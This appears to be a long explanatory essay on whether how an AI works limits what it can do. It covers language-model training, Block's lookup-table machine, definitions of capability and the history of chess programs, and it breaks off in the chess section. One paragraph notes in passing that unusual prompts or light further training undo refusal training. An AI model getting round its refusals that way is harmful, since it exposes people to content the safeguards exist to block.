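# Does how an AI works limit what it can do? Mechanism, behaviour and capability

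## The question and the terms it turns on

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people often reason from how a system works to what it can never do. IBM's Deep Blue, which relied on very fast search, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, despite the argument that a computer could never beat the best human players because it only searches through moves and lacks a grandmaster's judgement. People now reason the same way about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Yann LeCun, formerly the head of AI at Meta, argues that these models only predict the most likely next word. He grants that they are useful for writing code, but says that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", in remarks to Wired quoted in The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

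The failure of the chess prediction does not discredit the pattern. Anyone who knows that a pocket calculator's display has eight digits can say, without pressing a key, that it cannot show a nine-digit number. Knowing how a thing works does sometimes justify saying that it can never do something, but it is difficult to tell when.

### What counts as mechanism

The mechanism of a system is how it produces its behaviour, and it has three parts. The architecture is the structure of the computation that training does not change, such as the number of layers in a network and how they connect. The training objective is the score that training pushes up or down, such as the error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The third part is the process that runs when somebody uses the finished system, such as a chess program working through possible sequences of moves or a language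 model producing an answer token by token.

Philosophers of science use the word "mechanism" more narrowly, to mean an organised set of components whose activities and interactions produce some phenomenon (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). By that definition, a training objective is not strictly part of the mechanism, because after training it affects the model only through the weights it helped to shape. This report still discusses it because many claims about limits start from it. "It predicts the next word" can describe either a model's training objective or the process that runs when the model is used, and neither description explains what happens inside the network. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, calls mixing up the two "a confusion of levels".

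### How a language model is built

A language model reads and writes tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The pieces need not be meaningful or suited to arithmetic. The earlier GPT-3 took 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which helps explain why such models had trouble with multi-digit sums.

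The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes current practice in unusual detail, covering six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 61 layers and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. It has about 379 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses roughly 24 billion of them to process any one token. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to that list, weighted by relevance, so that the numbers for "it" come to reflect which noun "it" stands for. Networks of this design are called transformers. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

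Pre-training gives the weights their values. Developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, and at each position the network assigns a probability to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty at position *i* is

$$-\log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats. The K2 Team trained their largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of two models from that Chinese company. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 training data are synthetic,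 meaning that software generated them for the purpose, so "trained on the internet" is now only partly accurate.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper asked GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, who was president in 1880. The model continued with a made-up passage, in textbook style, about a president who resigned under fire. GPT-2 is very weak, as Piper says, but even a strong base model does not reliably follow instructions.

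Post-training makes the model usable. Developers train it further on examples of requests with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training favours whatever earned a reward. In one common form, the reward comes from human preferences. In another, now central for mathematics and programming, it depends on whether the result is correct. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialised versions of their largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. Each version worked in an environment such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model and used demonstrations to repair the remaining gaps.

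A reward of this kind does not depend on matching text that someone has already written, which matters for any argument that assumes the model has only ever learned to predict text. Still, pre-training, which continues to use text prediction, takes most of the computing power, and the K2 Team credit it with most of the model's knowledge.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates the effect with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube" and justified each clue. A model that wrote out steps listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Part of the explanation is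 that each new token requires another pass through all the layers, and the output of one pass becomes input to the next. A model that writes a thousand tokens before answering has therefore done far more computation in sequence than a model that answers immediately. It is less clear that the steps are a faithful record of reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

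Finally, developers put software called scaffolding around the model. The scaffolding runs the web searches or program code that the model's output calls for, and feeds the results back in as more tokens. A model that works towards a goal this way, over many steps and with little supervision, is an AI agent.

### Two theses that do not contradict each other

On the behavioural standard, what a system does settles what it is capable of, regardless of how it does it. This standard is easily mistaken for a stronger claim about intelligence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds flawless conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic stored table. According to Millière and Buckner, most philosophers deny that such a machine would be intelligent. Someone who accepts the behavioural standard for capability can agree with them and still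 say that Blockhead is capable of holding the conversations.

The ceiling thesis is that some mechanisms cannot reach general intelligence (roughly, the range of intellectual work that people can do) however much data, computing power or time they get. LeCun is a prominent critic of language models on these lines, though his phrase "not going to lead to" is a little weaker than the thesis, since it could describe a poor approach as well as an impossible one. As The News summarises his reasons, the models lack grounding in the physical world and keep no lasting memory of their interactions, working only within a fixed window of text. He has raised $1.03 billion for a company, AMI, to build an alternative.

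A person can accept both the behavioural standard, which is a rule about how to measure, and the ceiling thesis, which is a forecast of what the measurements will show. For example, a physiologist can agree that only timing a runner establishes how fast they ran a mile, and still predict from facts about muscle and oxygen that nobody will run one in under three minutes. Replying that only the timing counts would not answer the prediction.

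The two sides conflict when someone claims more than their thesis supports. Even if behaviour decides what a system can do, its mechanism may still help predict the result before anyone tests it. And a prediction of failure is no reason to discount a success. Piper was criticising a June 2025 article in The Atlantic, in which Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". That sentence combines a description, a claim of impossibility and a prediction, and no test result bears on any of them until someone says what would count as understanding.

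Sometimes the word is used to mean consciousness, which is when there is something it is like to be the system. Whether a system is conscious is a different question from what it can do. Some philosophers hold that consciousness depends on a living, metabolising body. If they are right, no silicon computer will be conscious, but that would not settle whether one could prove a theorem or run a company.

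The remaining dispute is whether knowing a mechanism justifies a prediction that behaviour has not yet confirmed. Millière and Buckner think it sometimes does, because mathematicians can use the architecture alone to prove bounds on what a transformer computes. But they consider facts about the untrained network insufficient to answer most questions about the capacities of language models. A network trained only to predict text may turn out to translate or solve mathematical problems, and researchers have to study the trained model to find out. Critics reply that such abilities often look less surprising once someone searches the training data for examples of them. This reply has some merit, but tracing an ability to the data afterwards is much easier than predicting it beforehand.

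### Limits in principle and limits in practice

A limit in principle holds with any amount of resources, while a limit in practice holds because the resources needed are out of reach. Blockhead's table could in principle cover every conversation up to a given length. But with a vocabulary the size of K2-Horizon's, there are about 10<sup>540</sup> sequences of 100 tokens and only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever build the table. A limit in practice may therefore be as permanent as a limit in principle, and a proof that a mechanism could do something in principle may have very little practical value.

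Engineering can ease other practical limits. Standard attention relates every token to all the tokens before it, so the total computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A million-token text is 125 times as long as the 8,000-token stretches on which the K2 Team pre-trained, and needs about 15,600 times as much computation for attention. DeepSeek-AI describes this as a prohibitive bottleneck for very long texts, and changed the architecture to ease it. Its new attention layers compress the stored information about earlier tokens, and some of them then use only a selection of it. By the company's own estimates, the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model, working with a million tokens, needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor needed and 10% of the memory for the stored information. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the quadratic growth of standard attention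 that language models would never handle a million tokens.

### Limits on a part and limits on the whole

Transformers provably cannot solve certain problems "without specific architectural modifications or inference strategies", as Millière and Buckner put it. Chain of thought is one such strategy. A single pass through a fixed stack of layers cannot solve some problems that require many steps in sequence, but a model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back can solve more of them with the same layers and weights. The bounds still hold for a single pass, which is one component of the system.

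Tools can make up for a weakness in how a model works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access, content processing and other software. A network that receives 941 as "9" and "41" has a handicap in arithmetic, but a system can avoid that handicap by passing its sums to a calculator.

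Inferring from the whole to the part can mislead too. A correct product from the calculator is no evidence about the network's own arithmetic. Someone who answers every proven limit by adding another part may show that the system can do the task, while conceding that the original mechanism can't. LeCun's complaint about memory is an example. Developers now give agents a memory tool for storing information and retrieving it later. One can count that as a language model overcoming the limit, or as a different mechanism that contains a language model.

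The choice affects whether past predictions look right. Since January 2025, according to the same survey, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A prediction that larger pre-trained models would stall could therefore be right while a prediction that systems built on language models would stall is wrong. Anyone who claims there is a ceiling has to say whether it applies to one pass through the network, a model that can write out any number of steps, or the whole system with its tools.

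## Capability, performance and intelligence

A claim about a ceiling has to specify what counts as having or lacking a capability, as well as which system the ceiling applies to. A performance is what a system did on a particular occasion, such as passing an exam. Saying that the model can pass the exam attributes a capability to it, and also covers papers that nobody has set yet. A capability is what a system would reliably do under suitable conditions and within stated resources. Much of the disagreement about ceilings arises because people differ over which conditions are suitable and leave the resources unstated.

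### What it takes to be able to do something

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), separates capacities from dispositions. To a first approximation, a disposition is a list of conditionals stating only what output the system produces for a given input. The conditionals for a capacity also specify the internal state the system must be in to produce that output. Someone paralysed by the poison curare is not disposed to answer questions, but keeps the capacity to answer them. The same is true of someone who has decided that it is useful to look stupid. For a machine, the internal condition may simply be that its fuses are intact.

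The internal state must be restricted in some way, or everyone would be capable of almost everything. Block's example is Jimmy Carter, the former US president. There is a possible world in which surgeons gave Carter a womb, but it does not follow that the actual Carter has the capacity to bear children, because the capacities someone has are different from those they might have had.

Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting, or steering the model while it runs, can bring it out, and as absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. A ceiling would have to hold after any amount of training, so showing that today's model lacks a capability does not prove there is a ceiling.

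Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin give the fullest definition for language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, they say a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried. Their exact definition is relative to a test, which is a range of questions and a rule for what counts as success on each. The model has the capability if, under at least one set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across the questions when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, how software splits text into tokens, and the rule for picking a token from the network's probabilities.

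"Trying" in this sense does not imply that the model has a will. Harding and Sharadin propose to detect it by changing the question. Suppose a model gives 57 as the sum of 23 and 34. If it is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but changing the plus sign to the word "plus" should not. Now suppose the user had also told the model to output 57 whatever the question. The answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 if the numbers changed. The model would not be trying to add, so its answer would not be evidence for or against its ability to add.

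On this account, training can hide a capability without removing it. Developers use reinforcement learning from human preferences to make models refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly reduces how often a model tries to produce, say, hate speech, and has little effect on whether it succeeds when it tries. Unusual prompts get around the refusals, and a little further training undoes them. Harding and Sharadin admit that the case is harder if no prompt could bring the behaviour back. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One fix they mention is to require that the model could succeed through some action it is reasonably likely to take.

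Whether a model succeeds also depends on how many attempts it gets. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them with a given amount of computation. Below a threshold close to zero, success is practically impossible, and above a second threshold it is reliable enough to rule out lucky guesses. Many interesting cases lie in between. A model that solves a problem on 1% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, and at least once in 500 attempts with probability 99%. If the problem is to write a program that passes certain tests, software can find the successful attempt, so the model and the software together solve the problem reliably with 500 times the computation. The model is of little use when nobody can tell which of the 500 answers is right.

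### What one failure or one success shows

Developmental psychologists have long had to infer what infants and animals know from behaviour that may not show it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) wants AI researchers to take the same care. Competence, a term he takes from linguistics, is the underlying knowledge that explains what a system can do. Unlike capability, it therefore refers to something inside the system.

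Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity and that poor control of their hands hid it. He describes a similar case with image-recognition networks, some of which confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". These labels do not prove that the networks see differently from people, because the networks have to choose from a fixed list that doesn't include "black and white bars on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, their choices agreed with the network's more often than chance would predict.

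Another of Firestone's examples concerns the limits of what a system can do. Many image networks labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant", and some researchers took this to reveal a crucial difference between artificial and biological vision. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the category, and these networks classified by shape and labelled the picture "cat". The original failure was real and repeatable, but it came from the training data, not from a limit in the mechanism.

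Failures can also have mundane causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists random instability in the output, ambiguous wording, and software that misreads the format of an answer. It attributes failures to a weak capability only when they recur across a group of similar questions. Even a recurring failure may come from an earlier step of the task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, proposes measuring success on a task with no help, with correct answers to the prerequisite steps, and with wrong answers to them. If a model cannot say which month on a chart had the highest sales, but can do so once someone types in the figures, its weakness is in reading the chart, not in comparing numbers.

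Some failures remain after all these checks. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only show that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee they named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Firestone argues that this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. His machine example is an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

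Kim and colleagues described this as a fundamental inability of feedforward networks, in which signals run only from input to output. Firestone agreed that the difference was probably deep, but he limited his conclusion to the designs they had tested and noted that other researchers had already found an inefficient architectural workaround. His caution seems right, because the experiment is good evidence about the nine networks tested but much weaker evidence about others that could be built from similar parts.

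A success can also mislead. Harding and Sharadin discuss BERT, a language model from Google that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found that simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, largely explained the scores. BERT's performance fell on examples they wrote so that these rules would give the wrong answer. In another case, researchers testing GPT-4 on a standard set of questions about cause and effect found that it had memorised most of the set.

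A memoriser can still have some ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin, who seems to distinguish real Ming vases from forgeries but has actually memorised which is which. If he works for an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has seen before, he has the ability in that setting. If he had memorised every Ming vase, they think it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries. Memorising becomes a defect when he is shown a vase he has not seen before.

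On their definition, a model can do a task if it would succeed under at least one set of suitable conditions, so showing that it cannot means ruling out every such set. A tester can try a thousand prompts and still miss the one that works. Failed tests can make inability increasingly likely, as they did with Nim, but they cannot establish it. A proof about the mechanism could in principle do so, because it can cover every prompt at once, which is a good reason not to dismiss arguments from mechanism without examining them.

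### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Capabilities are always for something in particular, so a definition of general intelligence has to say how to combine them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They give it a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

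Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that rewards the agent for some of what it does. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments carry more weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The definition depends only on behaviour, so two agents that would act identically in every environment get the same score, even if they work differently inside.

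In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by skill, or how well a system performs a task. Developers can give a system skill through hand-written rules or enough training data, so a high score may reflect their work more than the system's intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how much the tasks differ from those it has already seen. By this definition, if two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, the one that needed ten practice games is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million. Chollet also published ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to test for intelligence in this sense.

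Applying Chollet's definition of intelligence requires facts about a system's history that its current behaviour may not reveal, so the definition is not purely behavioural. If language models learn far less from each example than people do, they are less intelligent in Chollet's sense. It doesn't follow that there is any task they cannot learn, since more data can make up for poor efficiency. But poor efficiency does limit capability where data are scarce, for example in a new field with only a few results to learn from.

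### Block's machine

Block's argument from the machine nicknamed Blockhead is about intelligence in another sense, the possession of thought or reason. He argues against behaviourism about intelligence, but first makes it as strong as he can. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. A crude behaviourist would define intelligence as passing this test. Block strengthens this definition by replacing passing with a disposition to pass, because a machine might pass by luck or fail for some irrelevant reason.

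Judges are also easy to fool. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and rephrasing the user's sentences. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define a "sensible" reply without assuming what intelligence is. Finally, he replaces the disposition with a capacity, because a paralysed or uncooperative person may still be intelligent. At least in conversation, intelligence is then the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

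He instead defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, one system could be fully intelligent and another not intelligent at all, even if both would behave the same way in every circumstance.

The argument starts from the finite number of possible one-hour typed conversations. A person can type only so many characters in an hour, and there are only so many ways to arrange them. A very large and clever team could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give if her nephew asked her to answer silly questions at a teletype. The machine only looks up replies in this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine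 finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and types the fourth.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the interrogator types, so it has the capacity that the behaviourist identified with intelligence. But according to Block, anyone who knows how it works can see that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. The capacity is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

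Block's argument does not limit what a machine can do. It depends on the machine conversing successfully, because a machine that failed in conversation would not be a counterexample to behaviourism. Block contrasts the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. The machine has its own capacity to reply because its programmers finished their work before the conversation began, whereas the radio relies on the other person hearing each question. It is therefore a mistake to cite Block as showing that some AI system will never manage a task.

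He also allows that an intelligent system could work differently from people. He imagines Martians who trade, argue and make films with us, but whose psychology turns out to be very different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that certain kinds of processing are too simple to count as intelligent, and he admits that he cannot say exactly what "richness" the machine lacks. The argument therefore depends heavily on the reader agreeing with him about an extreme case. It gives little guidance about a neural network, which is neither a list of replies nor much like a person.

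Chollet's definition helps explain the verdict. The machine could appear to learn a new card game from an interrogator during the hour, because its list would contain the replies of someone picking up the rules. Chollet would still give it no credit, because the programmers had supplied all those replies beforehand.

Block's other example is a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to match them. He plays Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply back to the first, and so on. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones must either win one game and lose the other or draw both, however little he knows about chess. Block uses the example to show that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows performance to mislead when it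 merely reflects someone else's intelligence.

In terms of capability, Jones is more like the radio than like Aunt Bertha. If one grandmaster leaves, Jones can no longer play, so the capability belongs to Jones and the two grandmasters together. Removing a component in this way is a useful test for any AI system that may be getting its answers from elsewhere.

### Objections to the machine

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. This objection needs a flaw in the machine's behaviour that no list of replies could avoid. A bad reply is not enough, because every reply is sensible by stipulation. A critic who finds a bad one has found a mistake in the programmers' list, and Block can ask for a better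 list. The machine is also ignorant of recent events, since the programmers recorded everything in advance, but Block answers that an intelligent person who had spent 25 years on a desert island would be just as ignorant.

A more common objection is that the table is too large to build. Block takes an estimate that there are 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words, assumes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, conversations. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible. Behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is, and a single coherent counterexample refutes such an account even if the machine it describes is physically impossible.

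He also suggests ways to shrink the store of conversations, such as arranging them as a branching tree, restricting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, or adding some of ELIZA's tricks. He concedes that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion. By his figures, a tree with one stored reply to each possible remark still has to allow for 10<sup>15</sup> different remarks at every turn, so five turns take 10<sup>75</sup> replies and six take 10<sup>90</sup>. The observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even if each atom could hold a whole reply, there would be too few for the sixth turn.

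Stuart Shieber replies to Block in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) by asking how long a memorising machine could sustain a conversation under the laws of physics, given the age of the universe and the time that communication takes. He concludes that the limit is too short for the exchange to count as a Turing test. If he is right, the memorising machine could not pass a real test, so it gives no reason to doubt that passing one is sufficient evidence of intelligence. Block can accept the physics and keep his conclusion about the concept of intelligence. Block also speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case his machine might fit inside a human head, but there is no evidence that matter is infinitely divisible.

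The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already included limited resources in their account of intelligence. In a passage that Block quotes, they describe the task of intelligence as averting "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". If each extra step in a problem multiplies the work by ten, ten extra steps multiply it by ten billion, and an intelligent system has to avoid most of that work. A behaviourist could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search.

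Block answers that if the definition requires only that a system postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine may qualify. If it requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail to qualify, because our own thinking may use methods that would explode on longer problems and work only because the ones we meet are short. He adds that the amendment gives up behaviourism anyway, since it places a condition on what happens inside the system.

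That last point seems correct. The dilemma is less convincing outside pure logic, because on the numbers above the machine cannot postpone the explosion for even a few minutes of open conversation. Block avoids this difficulty with another case, a computer that predicts someone's replies by calculating the motion of every particle in their body. The computation it needs does not obviously explode as the conversation gets longer, and he thinks it arguably isn't intelligent either, though he admits he has only sketched the argument.

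Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that nobody can prove that no program could hold a human conversation of a fixed length, because a table listing a reply to every possible exchange exists as a mathematical object. Anyone who says that computers in general cannot do it must therefore mean that no program of feasible size and speed could. Such claims fall under complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size. An argument can still show that a particular mechanism, such as a network with a fixed number of layers, is limited in principle, but only if it uses some feature of that mechanism.

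### What limited memory reveals about mechanism

The same arithmetic lets us infer mechanism from behaviour. If a system answers more questions than it could have stored answers to, it must be working out at least some of them.

Kang-Sin Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. If the room can pass for a Chinese speaker, it must handle sums with any numbers the questioner chooses. There are infinitely many sums, so a finite book cannot list all the answers and must contain a method. More generally, Choi says that a system memorises a subject if its description must grow with the number of different answers it gives, and knows the subject if a description of fixed length can yield unlimited answers.

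Assuming infinitely many questions makes the proof easy, but the assumption is doubtful. No questioner will live long enough to ask that many, and no person can multiply numbers of unlimited length either. Block points out, in reply to a related objection, that a standard people would fail is of little use as a definition of intelligence. In practice, the number of questions that might come up matters relative to how much the system can store.

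For multiplication, one can calculate whether a network could have stored all the answers. At 16 bits each, a common choice, the 379 billion weights of the largest K2-Horizon model can hold about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. There are about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> different pairs of eight-digit numbers, and each product takes up to 54 bits, so a full multiplication table would need about 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits, some 36,000 times what the weights can hold. If a network of that size correctly multiplied 100 randomly chosen pairs without a calculator, stored answers could not explain it. A shorter encoding of the table would have to use the rule that connects the numbers to their products, and using that rule is a form of calculation.

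The random choice is important because a fixed benchmark of a few thousand questions takes up almost no space. High marks on published questions are therefore compatible with pure recall, as GPT-4's results on cause and effect showed. The inference also depends on counting all the memory a system can reach. A model with web access can reach far more text than its weights could store, and may find the answer already worked out.

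Open conversation is harder to assess because nobody has a good count of how many distinct questions there are. Many questions have much the same answer, and a system might combine a modest store of phrases with rules for adapting them. Block thought that a small set of stored conversations plus some tricks might do as well as most people, since people get bored and misread things. Broad success on unfamiliar questions makes such a hybrid less plausible, but does not rule it out with nearly the certainty that the sizes give for multiplication.

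Nobody needs this kind of inference for ELIZA, because reading its code is enough to expose its tricks, as Constant Bonard (2024) observes in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* The same approach fails for large neural networks, because researchers can know every weight without understanding how the weights work together. Bonard therefore recommends behavioural tests designed around specific mental abilities, like those psychologists use with people, whose brains nobody fully understands either. Besides ruling out a lookup table, such tests can help show which of two possible mechanisms a system uses, if the two would lead to different mistakes.

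A system that does not use a lookup table could still work in many other ways. A pocket calculator computes its products rather than looking them up, and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. But ruling out a table does count against the common claim that language models only repeat their training data. If a model reliably answers questions that are too numerous to store and too new to have been in the data, that claim is false for that model and cannot be used to argue that there is a limit to what it can do.

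## Brute-force search in chess

For decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people who knew how chess programs worked argued about how well such programs could ever play. Some of their forecasts were specific enough to be proved wrong, so chess is a useful example of how inferring a program's limits from its mechanism can go wrong.

### What people expected of a champion

In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. People play good chess by thinking hard, so it was natural to suppose that a machine would have to think too. In 1957 Simon forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years. According to *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* (The Spokesman-Review, February 1996), he also helped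 design a program meant to follow a grandmaster's thought processes.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was much more doubtful. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that a human player first focuses on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague sense of the whole position, and then counts out particular moves. Programs could only count out moves, and the number of possible continuations grows too fast for them to look far ahead by counting alone.

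Research on human players seemed to support him. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes how the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud as they studied positions from tournament games. The best players chose better possibilities to analyse than slightly weaker players did, but did not analyse more of them. Neil Charness later followed a player who rose from weak amateur to one of Canada's leading masters. After nine years, the player knew far more about chess but analysed positions no more extensively than at the start.

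In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that any program that could beat anyone at chess would not be exclusively a chess program. As Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter thought such programs would be "programs of general intelligence" and might decline a game because they would rather talk about poetry. Kasparov made a similar argument in 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors. Hoekenga quotes him as saying that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he thought impossible.

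Dreyfus, Hofstadter and Kasparov all assumed that a machine could play chess at the highest level only by using something like the method humans use. Dreyfus inferred from what programs do what they would fail at, while Hofstadter and Kasparov inferred from the difficulty of chess what else a successful machine would be able to do.

### Minimax and the evaluation function

The possible continuations of a chess game form a tree. Each legal move by one side, called a half-move or ply, is a branch, and each reply branches again. Since the rules bring every game to an end, a machine could in principle follow every branch to a win, a loss or a draw, then work backwards to find perfect play. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, showed that this is impractical. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side, there are around 10<sup>120</sup> continuations.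 A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

Shannon's solution was to look a few moves ahead and then estimate who stands better. The rule that makes the estimate is the evaluation function. He gave an example, which can be written as

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

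Each Δ is White's number minus Black's. The letters *K*, *Q*, *R*, *B*, *N* and *P* count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *D*, *S* and *I* count pawns with particular weaknesses, and *M* counts the legal moves a side has. A queen is worth nine pawns, and the king is worth 200 so that no other advantage can make up for losing it. Shannon called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates, and said a real program should include many more terms.

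The program combines these estimates using minimax, which assumes that each side will choose its best move. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The program evaluates the nine resulting positions. White's first option is worth +1 if Black's best reply to it leads to a position scored +1. If the other two options are worth −7 and −6, White should play the first. To look further ahead, the program starts at the end of each line and works back, taking the minimum where Black chooses and the maximum where White does.

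The estimates are unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White captures a queen on the last move the program examines, White appears to be a queen ahead, even if Black will recapture immediately. Shannon therefore wanted programs to keep searching such lines until the position was quiet.

Shannon described two strategies. A type A program examines every line to a fixed depth. At three moves by each side, it must evaluate about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at one position per microsecond, a speed he considered very optimistic. He concluded that it would be "both slow and a weak player". One chess master in De Groot's studies, by comparison, considered 44 positions before choosing a move. A type B program follows forcing lines, such as checks and captures, until they settle down, and ignores moves that look pointless. Shannon expected this type to play a fairly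 strong game.

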